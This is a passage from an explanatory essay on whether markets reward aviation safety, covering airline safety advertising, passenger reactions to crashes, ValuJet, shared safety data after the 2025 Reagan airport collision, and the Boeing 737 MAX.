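| All accidents, one airline twice as safe | 4 and 2 | About 11 million |
| Least safe and safest groups of countries | 1.25 and 0.07 | About 5 million |

Counting all accidents, not only fatal ones, would shorten the comparison, but it would still take too long. Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, found that US passenger airlines averaged four accidents of all kinds per million departures from 1990 to 2006. At around that rate, the comparison would take 11 years, and by then both airlines might have new planes and new managers. Other data, such as engine shutdowns in flight, would build up faster, but Savage notes that they can be hard to obtain and interpret.

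The last row uses the death risks for 2000 to 2007 that Savage cites as a stand-in for accident rates. Researchers do find differences that large, especially when they pool the records of many airlines. *Airline Safety* (Higgins, 1987) used ten years of fatal accidents to estimate the risk on 157 airlines. The large American carriers and the big international flag carriers had much lower estimated risks than small international airlines and the American airlines founded after deregulation in 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes.

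Car makers avoided this problem because testers can crash a car on purpose. An airline's safety depends on its maintenance, training and management, which nobody can test as directly. In 1991 American Airlines' chief executive, Robert Crandall, said it was time for airlines to compete on the quality of their maintenance as well as their ham sandwiches. American had already sketched a commercial in case the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, began publishing figures for each airline. The FAA still did not rank airlines by safety, and American never made the commercial.

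### What a safety claim risks

Even an airline that could prove its safety claim might regret making it. In the example, the safer airline still has about a 10% chance of a fatal crash in any year, and a 63% chance over ten years. Steven Fink, a crisis-management consultant, compared advertising safety to playing "Russian roulette". One crash can end an airline's claim to a perfect record, whereas a car maker's good crash-test result remains valid after someone dies in one of its cars.

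Marketing staff also fear that mentioning safety will remind people of danger and put some off flying. GM made a similar argument against Ford's 1956 safety campaign. The airline executives and advertising consultants who say this rely on experience and instinct, and cite no experiments.

Airlines hint at safety instead of advertising it directly. American's spokesman told The Holmes Report that the company advertised the skill and training of its pilots and mechanics, and left customers to draw their own conclusions. One competitor thought even this was too bold and said American was "riding for a fall".

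El Al, the Israeli airline, didn't need to advertise how careful it was, because it had a better way to show passengers. It made them arrive two hours early for security checks, when other airlines asked for one hour, and they could see its guards at work. This approach works much better for protection against attackers than for maintenance, which happens out of sight.

### What passengers and investors do after a crash

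People's opinions about airline safety poorly predict whether they will fly. In a poll in early 1989, after Lockerbie and several other accidents, 64% of Americans said flying was less safe than five years earlier, and 20% said it was safer. Yet The Holmes Report found no sign that air travel was becoming less popular.

Airlines insure themselves against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they can't insure against losing customers, so lost demand is the main financial penalty they could face from the market. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied nearly all fatal US airline accidents from 1960 to 1985, comparing each airline's traffic after a crash with an estimate of what it would normally have been. They found little or no effect on demand for crashes before deregulation, and only weak signs of one for later crashes.

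The loss is usually given as 10 to 15% of one month's demand, but this result was less certain than that figure suggests. Moses and Savage put the loss at about $40 million in revenue for an average-sized jet airline, but report that the shares of an airline that crashed lost only $4.5 million in value on average. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because an airline saves very little when it flies with empty seats. Investors apparently expected a much smaller loss of business. On the other hand, airlines may cut fares after a crash to keep their planes full, in which case the traffic figures would understate the damage.

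Whichever figure is right, shareholders lose little compared with the harm a crash does. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at $10 million, which is in the usual range, the deaths alone cost $1 billion. The shareholders' $4.5 million loss, even if tripled for inflation, is less than 2% of that $1 billion. Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage cites a study of crashes in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999 in which the airline lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months, or a little over half a month's traffic in total.

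A crash could help rival airlines by sending them passengers, or hurt them by frightening people off flying. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate the two effects. They measured how much each rival's routes overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed, then fitted an equation of this form to rivals' abnormal share returns:

abnormal return = a + b × overlap

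If passengers switch airlines after a crash, rivals that overlap more with the airline that crashed should gain more. If a crash frightens people off flying in general, even a rival with no overlap should lose. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects in American data from 1978 to 1996.

Whether a crash helps or hurts rival airlines seems to depend on how many people die. According to *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, rivals' share prices rise after accidents with few deaths and fall after major disasters. An airline that advertised its safety after a major disaster would be trying to win customers while the whole industry was losing them.

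In US fare and passenger data from 1984 to 1997, passengers did not switch in measurable numbers to other large airlines after a large airline crashed, and those airlines did not start price wars to attract them. Small airlines, however, lost passengers after these crashes. When a small airline crashed, other small airlines raised their fares, perhaps because they expected to gain some of its customers. Small airlines therefore have the strongest reason to advertise their safety, but their claims are probably the least likely to be believed.

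### ValuJet and Kiwi

ValuJet grew quickly in the mid-1990s by flying old planes and charging very low fares. On 11 May 1996 one of its DC-9s crashed in the Florida Everglades after a fire in the cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board.

Officials had known about ValuJet's problems. Mary Schiavo, the Transportation Department's inspector general, wrote in Newsweek that she had avoided the airline because of its many mishaps, according to Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996). The FAA had also been watching ValuJet closely, and an engine fire in 1995 had forced 60 people to evacuate a plane in Atlanta. Most passengers lacked this inside knowledge and kept buying the cheap tickets.

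ValuJet's traffic in May was 6% lower than a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet Crash Takes a Toll on the Airline; Traffic Off 6%*. The crash probably reduced traffic by more than that, because it happened after the first ten days of the month and the airline had been expanding. But most of ValuJet's customers were still flying with it weeks after a disaster that dominated the news.

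The FAA did far more damage to ValuJet's business than passengers did. FlightGlobal reports that the agency's audit found poor records and careless maintenance, including a tailcone that a mechanic in his first job had rigged wrongly. The FAA grounded the airline in June. A Department of Transportation order shows that ValuJet got its operating certificate back on 29 August, but it did not fly again until 30 September, so it lost all its ticket revenue for more than three months.

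ValuJet sold thousands of $19 tickets when it returned to service, according to Aviation Week's *Consultant takes dim view of ValuJet's $19 fare*. The Air Travelers Association, a new consumer group, gave ValuJet an F for safety and every other American airline an A (Aviation Week's *ValuJet Fails Safety Ratings By Air Travelers Association*). These grades could warn people about one notorious airline, but they gave the others no reason to improve.

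Low fares were not enough to save ValuJet's name, and in 1997 the company announced a merger with AirTran, a smaller airline, and took that airline's name. It also hired an advertising agency to win back customers (The Vindicator, *AIRTRAN Airline holds its own in market*). In Klein and Leffler's terms, ValuJet had lost its collateral, the money it had spent on building a brand. But the company survived and later prospered under the new name.

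Other new airlines suffered even though they had not crashed. Three days after the accident, the Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Airlines Experience Rough Air on Safety Issue* discussed Kiwi International Air Lines, another low-fare company, alongside ValuJet. Kiwi responded with advertisements that boasted of its "perfect safety record". *Fly the Branded Skies* describes these advertisements but does not reproduce them.

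The boast did not save Kiwi either. The FAA grounded four of its Boeing 727s after finding irregularities involving its pilots, and Kiwi filed for bankruptcy protection on the day ValuJet resumed flying. The aviation reporter O'Toole wrote at the time that Kiwi's president called the ValuJet crash a turning point. Kiwi also blamed its debts, so the crash may only have hastened its failure. But Aviation Week's *Startup Carriers Still Smarting From By ValuJet Fallout* reports that new jet airlines in most of the country had suffered from the bad publicity all summer.

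Passengers had some reason to avoid new airlines as a group. Savage reports that airlines founded in the early 1990s had worse safety records than established ones, although those founded in the early 1980s had not. But a careful new airline had no quick way to show that it was an exception. Kiwi's perfect record covered only a few years, in which even a fairly dangerous airline would probably have had no fatal crash.

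Publicity pushed the whole industry to act. In December 1996 airlines said they would voluntarily install equipment to deal with cargo-hold fires, though they did not expect to start until the following October. A consultant quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *A Year After ValuJet Crash, Public Pushes Airline Safety* (1997) said they had announced it early for the publicity. By acting together, the airlines could reassure passengers without any one airline claiming to be safer than the others.

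### How much does regulation explain?

Government rules may leave airlines with little to advertise, because every airline has to meet a high standard. Savage notes that most mainstream American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records. This is only weak evidence for the explanation because, as the coin-toss calculation shows, one airline could be twice as safe as another for decades without the difference reaching statistical significance.

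Fines alone are unlikely to hold airlines to that standard. Funari found that the FAA imposed about 45 fines a year on passenger airlines between 1990 and 2006, averaging $25,000, and that more than half were below $10,000. The fines had a negligible effect on the major airlines' safety. An airline's share price did not change significantly when the FAA announced a fine, even one of more than $1 million.

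Lawsuits seem to matter more than fines. For an average airline, ten more lawsuits in a quarter were associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries later on. This is only a correlation, but it fits the laboratory result that liability disciplines sellers better than reputation does. The FAA's strongest threat is to ground an airline, as happened to ValuJet and Kiwi, and a study of fines does not measure the effect of that threat.

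The link between low profits and accidents also appears to be stronger among small airlines. Savage describes a later study of 12 major and 18 regional American airlines from 1980 to 2002, which found much the same pattern as the study of 1957 to 1986. The link was statistically significant for the regional airlines, though only at the 10% level, and not for the major ones. In the Canadian study, small airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records than other small airlines. An airline in that position has little future profit to protect, and its passengers are unlikely to know about its finances.

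## Why do rival airlines share safety data?

American airlines compete on fares and routes, but nearly all of them send records of their crews' mistakes and close calls to a shared pool, where analysts look for hazards. In this arrangement, called precompetitive sharing, rivals pool safety information and agree not to compete on it.

Each airline has a stake in its rivals' safety, because a major disaster frightens passengers away from flying in general. Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a hazard that nearly causes an accident at one airline may cause one at another. Because airlines rarely advertise safety, they lose little by helping a competitor become safer.

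Pooling data also makes rare problems easier to see. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, points out that many operators don't generate enough data to understand their own risks. Suppose a confusing landing procedure leads to a dangerous error once in every 100,000 flights. An airline with 200,000 flights a year will see about two cases and may blame both on the individual pilots. A group of airlines with 9 million flights a year will see about 90 and may notice that most happened at the same airport.

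But the same records could hurt whoever supplied them. A pilot who admits a mistake could lose their licence, and an airline that keeps a list of close calls is creating evidence that lawyers, journalists and regulators could use against it. Airlines would not share their records until they and the government had made it safe to do so.

### Reports without punishment

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that another airliner had been in the same situation on the same approach only weeks earlier, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Safety Data Through Trust and Collaboration*. The earlier flight was operated by United Airlines, which had warned its own pilots but had no way of passing the warning to TWA's.

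In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report problems in confidence. NASA runs it because people would be reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the process. Experts read each report and issue an alert if the danger is urgent. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove anything that identifies anyone involved, and put the result in a public database. A federal rule stops the FAA from using the reports in enforcement.

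In the 1990s airlines started similar programmes for their own employees, which could deal with problems inside a particular company. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reviews each report and decides what to fix. The airline cannot discipline anyone on the basis of an accepted report, and the FAA cannot release it to the public. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or lying. Unions matter because pilots decide whether to report, and they are more likely to trust a process that includes their own representative. The FAA later created a matching programme for air traffic controllers.

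Pilots can't report what they didn't notice, so airlines also began to analyse flight recorder data from ordinary flights. Software searches the recordings for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. Since 2001 a federal rule has barred the FAA from using this data to punish airlines or crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines' agreements with pilots' unions usually let only a few people find out who was flying.

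### From crashes to warning signs

After the ValuJet disaster and other crashes of 1996, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that goal. Its members studied past accidents, looked for shared causes, and estimated how much risk each possible remedy would remove and what it would cost. They then agreed on remedies that each organisation would adopt voluntarily.

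By the mid-2000s, American airlines had very few crashes to learn from, so in October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to search for hazards in data from flights that had landed safely. Four airlines agreed to contribute at the start. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that handles the data, reports that 46 now do, covering more than 99% of American airline operations.

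The FAA pays for ASIAS but does not hold the airlines' raw data. It chose MITRE, which neither regulates the airlines nor competes with them, as a third party that could see every company's records. ASIAS's *About* attributes the trust between participants to a guarantee that people would use sensitive information only to advance safety. This rules out advertising, so an airline may learn that its record is better than average but cannot tell its customers.

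The guarantee keeps the best evidence about each airline's safety from passengers, so they are less likely to notice if an airline cuts back on safety. ASIAS relies on airlines cooperating rather than on customers rewarding the safer ones.

### Following one alarm

Suppose an airliner descending toward an airport gets too close to a helicopter. The airliner's collision-avoidance system tracks signals from nearby aircraft. It first warns the pilots to look for traffic, then directs them to climb or descend if the danger grows.

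The event can leave several records. The flight recorder stores the order, the pilots may file a report with their airline, and the controller may file one with the FAA. Under a separate agreement, the FAA and participating airlines can match the pilots' report with the controller's. The airline's committee reviews the pilots' report and may change the airline's training or procedures.

The airline also sends its data to MITRE, which removes identifying details and combines the event with events from other airlines. MITRE's analysts add radar tracks, weather and air traffic procedures, and may find that alarms cluster around one bridge or one runway. Participants see the combined results on a dashboard and can ask for further analysis, but they cannot look up a competitor's flights. Outsiders have much less access. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB may ask only about specific airline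 accidents, and it needs the ASIAS board's approval both to get the data and to publish it.

The FAA can respond to a local hazard by moving a route or rewriting a procedure. For a nationwide hazard, CAST can choose a remedy for the whole industry, such as new pilot training or a change to cockpit equipment. Analysts can then measure the effect by comparing alarms per 10,000 flights at the same place before and after the change. Flight Safety Foundation reports that CAST's remedies won acceptance largely because they were based on objective data and airlines could afford them.

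### The 83% fall

The best-known evidence for this kind of cooperation is that the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. MITRE's *Global Safety Data Aggregation Processing* (2021) counts the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) as one contributor to the fall, alongside newer aircraft, better air traffic management and regulation.

CAST measures fatality risk in full planeloads. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and a crash that kills a fifth of them counts as 0.2:

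fatality risk = (sum of the shares killed in each accident) / (number of flights)

Fatality risk is roughly the chance that someone on a randomly chosen flight will die. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents whose deaths add up to only 13.9 full planeloads, because most people on board survived most of them.

Percentages based on such small totals are unreliable. An average of 13.9 planeloads over 23 years is about three every five years. If the risk had never changed and each five-year period had averaged three total losses, chance alone would produce a fall of 83% or more from one period to the next about 6% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it could easily have made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

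Flying was also becoming safer in the rest of the world. Arnold Barnett of MIT found that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight has halved about every ten years (MIT News). At that rate, the US risk in 2008 would have been half its 1998 level, but it was only 17%. CAST could account for some of the difference. It may also have contributed to the worldwide trend, since airlines abroad adopted many of its remedies. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to technology. Airbus has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells the technology, but MITRE also lists new aircraft among the causes.

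ASIAS can't have contributed much to the 83%, because it began with four airlines in October 2007, when nearly all of the ten years had passed.

### Close calls near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. PSA Airlines, which operated the flight for American, took part in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS).

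The helicopter was flying along the Potomac on a published route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. Reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport went back decades. The NTSB collected these reports from separate systems, which cover different periods and may include some of the same events.

| Record | Period | Close calls with helicopters | Who had access |
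|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines | 2020 to 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011 to 2023 | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013 to 2024 | 90 | FAA, ASIAS |
| NASA's database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Orders to climb or descend, from flight recorders | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar tracks less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | FAA, ASIAS |

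News reports also cited a much larger number, the 15,214 times an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That figure overstates the danger, because in many of these cases the pilots could probably see each other and were keeping apart as the rules allowed. The 85 much closer passes are stronger evidence of danger.

These warnings were easier to find after the accident than before it. Only 85 of the 16,116 reports pilots had filed about the airport, or 0.5%, were about helicopters. One standard measure of safety is how often collision-avoidance systems order pilots to climb or descend, but the system on these aircraft doesn't give such orders below 900 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 300. By that measure the airport looked safer than most, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7. The system still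 gives milder warnings at lower heights, but around half of the airliners using the airport did not save them for later analysis.

ASIAS data had shown some risk near two bridges further from the airport, where aircraft were high enough for the collision-avoidance system to issue instructions. PSA reviewed ASIAS data every month, though the figures were three to six months old, and saw no unusual danger of a collision with helicopters. It had no access to the FAA's radar data on close passes, which the FAA itself hadn't been using to track them. The FAA's automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the agency's reviewers classed none of them as a near collision.

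The Army did not take part in ASIAS. In the 13 months before the collision, 79% of helicopter flights on the routes near the airport were military, so ASIAS covered almost every airline but not the operator that flew most of the helicopters. The Army didn't analyse its own helicopters' flight data for safety either, because the Pentagon required such a programme but had not funded it. As a result, the Army did not know that its crews often flew above the maximum height for the route. Pilots in the brigade involved told investigators they felt free to raise concerns, but they had filed no hazard reports in the previous year, so protection from punishment was evidently not enough to make people report.

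### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB's finding of probable cause faulted the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a landing path and for failing to review the route and act on warnings. It also faulted the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew for failing to do so. The NTSB listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

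Better sharing of safety data might have helped. Airliners often received alarms because of helicopters whose operators never found out. When one helicopter operator learned of its part in these events, it changed its procedures.

But some people had already found the hazard without a shared database. After a near collision in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the route. They later asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft eventually collided. The FAA refused, partly because it said "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground. Members of the group recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not moved the route. The investigators also found that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, despite the agency's protected reporting programme.

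Airlines also faced commercial pressure. The NTSB listed the number of arrivals and the airlines' habit of bunching flights among the contributing factors. Controllers coped partly by sending some aircraft to runway 33, whose approach crossed the helicopter route. Airlines can pool reports of close calls and still compete for the flights that make close calls more likely. An airline that gave up flights at a busy hour would bear the whole cost, while every airline using the airport would share the benefit.

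### Since the collision

The FAA has removed the stretch of route involved from its helicopter charts and redesigned nearby routes. By September 2026 it had reviewed helicopter routes in four other cities and was working on six more, according to *NTSB*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb (Ryan, 2026). But the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable. In November a task group warned that safety gaps remained around the airport, including a conflict over height requirements for routes (AIN's *Task Group*, 2026).

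One of the main disputes is whether to require receivers that show pilots where other aircraft are. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position but don't have to carry a receiver. The NTSB has pressed for receivers since 2008. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start writing a rule requiring them, then cancelled the instruction in 2018. In simulations of the accident, a receiver would have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before impact. CAST's voluntary approach had not put receivers in every cockpit, and an airline that bought them would have gained less while other aircraft did not broadcast.

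In November 2026, leading members of both houses of Congress agreed in principle to require ADS-B In receivers on civilian aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that they had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and Congress had not yet passed the bill.

The government has also strengthened the secrecy around voluntary reports. In October 2026 the FAA issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share, to encourage more sharing (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The NTSB wants the FAA to publish a database of close encounters between aircraft and to tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been involved in one. The two policies are compatible because pilots may stop admitting mistakes if their reports become public, but radar records an encounter whether or not anyone reports it.

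## Do aircraft makers lose sales when their planes prove unsafe?

Airlines know far more about aircraft than their passengers do. They employ engineers and pilots, keep maintenance records for every plane and negotiate purchases worth billions of dollars. They also lose revenue when regulators ground their aircraft. If any buyers can penalize a seller for an unsafe product, airlines should be able to.

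### The DC-10 after Chicago

On 25 May 1979 the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 tore off during take-off from Chicago. The plane crashed within a minute, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. American's mechanics had cracked the pylon, which joins the engine to the wing, by using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit. McDonnell Douglas, the plane's maker, recommended taking the engine off first, but American's method saved about 200 hours of labour per aircraft.

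US accident investigators blamed the maintenance damage, but they also criticised the design. The pylon was easy to damage during maintenance. When it broke away, it cut hydraulic lines, so the slats that gave the left wing extra lift retracted. The pilots also lost the warnings of an approaching stall. The division of blame mattered for sales because an airline that blamed only American Airlines' mechanics had no reason to avoid the DC-10.

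Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, used share prices to test whether the market punishes makers for unsafe designs. On average, a maker lost $21.3 million in value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and law and regulation did not seem to explain the whole loss. The loss was nearly five times the average loss to an airline's shareholders, but small compared with the harm a crash does.

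Share-price falls are also an uncertain measure of lost sales. Scheraga and Ornstein argue in *Market forces and airline safety* that airline shares move sharply after accidents because investors treat them as short-term investments, and that these movements give airlines no direct reason to improve safety. The same could be true of aircraft makers.

Airlines ordered few DC-10s after the Chicago crash, and McDonnell Douglas stopped making them at the end of the 1980s. The crash was probably not the main reason. Recession, expensive fuel and new twin-engined jets hurt both the DC-10 and Lockheed's TriStar, a similar three-engined jet. If the crash had been what mainly drove airlines away from the DC-10, the TriStar should have picked up those customers, but Lockheed announced in 1981 that it would stop making it.

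### A promise about training

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer case because investigators obtained the company's internal records. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, drew on an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737, and that a completely new plane was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which one analyst estimated would cost about $3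 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

Unlike Airbus, Boeing could offer existing 737 customers a plane that their pilots would need little retraining to fly. The FAA grades the training that pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft, and at "Level B" they can learn on a computer instead of in a flight simulator. This was worth a lot to airlines. In January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. At two pilots per four-hour session and 20 hours a day, training them all would take 420 days.

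Boeing promised Level B training, which requires no simulator, long before it knew whether the FAA would agree. In a December 2011 contract, it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new 737s interchangeably. It also agreed to cover training costs beyond ten hours. Boeing could eventually have owed nearly $400 million on Southwest's orders, including options. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX.

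The penalty clause may not have influenced the engineers directly. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the House committee that they were largely unaware of the contract. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have been only about 7 to 8% of that. But the promise to other customers also put pressure on the programme. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote in 2015 that failing to get Level B approval for one of the plane's other new systems would be a "planet-killer for the MAX".

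### How MCAS became dangerous

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose was pointing steeply upwards, engine thrust could push it up further and bring the plane closer to a stall. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column's resistance weaken, but FAA rules required it to stay smooth.

Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

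Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed, managers let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could do this repeatedly and relied on one sensor at a time. A Boeing military tanker already had a safer version, which used at least two sensors, activated only once and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls.

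The training promise affected what Boeing told others about the software. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that describing MCAS as new might lead to "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to treat it as an addition to an existing system. On the morning managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. The committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner did.

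In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and assumed that airline pilots would react faster.

The FAA approved Level B training in August 2016. Some foreign airlines still considered simulator training, and Forkner talked at least one out of it. He later boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing a "sick amount" of money.

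On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, until the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157. Indonesian investigators concluded that pilots who had never heard of MCAS could have mistaken it for the older system, which moved the stabiliser more slowly. They also found failures outside Boeing. A repair company had supplied a badly calibrated sensor, and the crew of the previous flight had not reported how they regained control.

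Boeing's lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and customers, naming it and identifying it as a new system. Its managers also defended the training goal on safety grounds, arguing that a pilot who flies both versions of the 737 on the same day is less likely to make mistakes if they handle alike. This is a good reason to make the two planes feel similar, but not to keep pilots from learning how the software could fail. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

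Airlines had the expertise to evaluate an aircraft, but they could not evaluate software whose risks Boeing had not explained, so the danger of MCAS was a credence attribute for them. They also did not know that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors was not working on most MAX aircraft. Boeing employees knew about the faulty alert, but the company kept delivering the planes.

### What two crashes cost

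Boeing's shares traded at $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and $440 four months after it. Investors evidently did not expect Boeing to lose many sales over this first crash. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety called the crash a "one off" and blamed the pilots. Even when buyers know about a fatal crash, they punish the maker only if they hold it responsible.

After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. By December 2019 Boeing's shares had fallen to $355, 19% below their level in March, which took roughly $48 billion off the company's value. The American stock market rose by about 11% over the same period. Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, so the rest of the fall might reflect investors' estimate of lost reputation. But other news also affects a share price over nine months,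 and in December the shares were only 7% below their level before the first crash.

Even $19 billion is about $55 million for each of the 346 people killed, far more than the $10 million at which a life is usually valued. So the punishment was large enough to make caution worthwhile. Paying the $400 million owed to Southwest would have been cheaper than risking a $19 billion loss if managers had seen even a 2 or 3% chance of disaster. They seem to have thought the chance was much lower, or never to have made the comparison.

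The 737 MAX's safety problems hurt Boeing mostly because regulators grounded the plane, which forced Boeing to compensate airlines and pay for slower production. It is much harder to find customers who left because they thought Boeing's planes were unsafe. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but the pandemic had left many airlines with no use for new aircraft.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of the two |
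|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

Boeing's deliveries fell mainly because it could not hand over the grounded MAX planes. Southwest had more reason than most customers to switch manufacturers. It expected the grounding to cut its 2019 operating income by $830 million, according to Carrier Management, and Flying reports that Boeing later paid it $428 million. But AVweb's *Boeing To Compensate Southwest For MAX Damages* reports that Southwest expected to receive most of its compensation as lower prices on existing and future Boeing orders, which gave it another reason to stay. In March 2021, four months after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again, Southwest ordered 100 more.

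### The door plug and the criminal case

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and limited Boeing to making 38 MAX planes a month.

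The failure also reopened a criminal case. In January 2021 prosecutors had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. The $2.5 billion settlement was mostly compensation for airlines. It included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, less than Boeing might have owed Southwest for breaking its training promise. In 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged.

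The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to prevent further violations of fraud law. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department chose not to prosecute, in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and spending on safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he thought the new agreement failed to hold Boeing to account.

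### Why customers stayed

Boeing's order backlog reached a record $745 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and included more than 6,300 airliners, according to Xinhua's *Boeing narrows Q3 net loss as revenue rises 4 pct* (2026). In October it won 165 orders, including 150 for the MAX, and had no cancellations, which Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026) calls its best October since 1997.

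Boeing's difficulty is making the planes. It delivered 161 airliners in the third quarter, and at that rate it would need almost ten years to fill its existing orders. KIRO 7's *Boeing’s 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025* (2026) reports that Boeing will miss its goal of delivering 500 MAX aircraft this year and plans to cut about 5% of its airliner workforce. Its airliner business lost $697 million in the third quarter.

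Airbus has a long waiting list too, so an airline that leaves Boeing must join the back of Airbus's queue. If an airline has ordered 100 jets that would each save it $2 million a year in fuel, a five-year delay costs it $1 billion. An airline that switches must also retrain its pilots and mechanics and buy new simulators and spare parts. These costs are especially high for Southwest, which flies only 737s. Southwest and Boeing were still amending their 2011 contract in December 2023 (Southwest Airlines, *Supplemental Agreement No. 21*, 2024).

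Boeing's promise that pilots would need little extra training to fly the new 737 made switching to another manufacturer even less attractive, because airlines could save on training by staying with Boeing. Microsoft's customers also found it costly to switch software. Airlines also have limited reason to pay to switch to a safer plane, because most passengers keep flying with an airline even after a crash.

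Boeing made a profit of $12 million or more on each MAX, so it had a lot to lose if its reputation suffered, but customers who can't easily switch to another manufacturer pose little threat to that profit.

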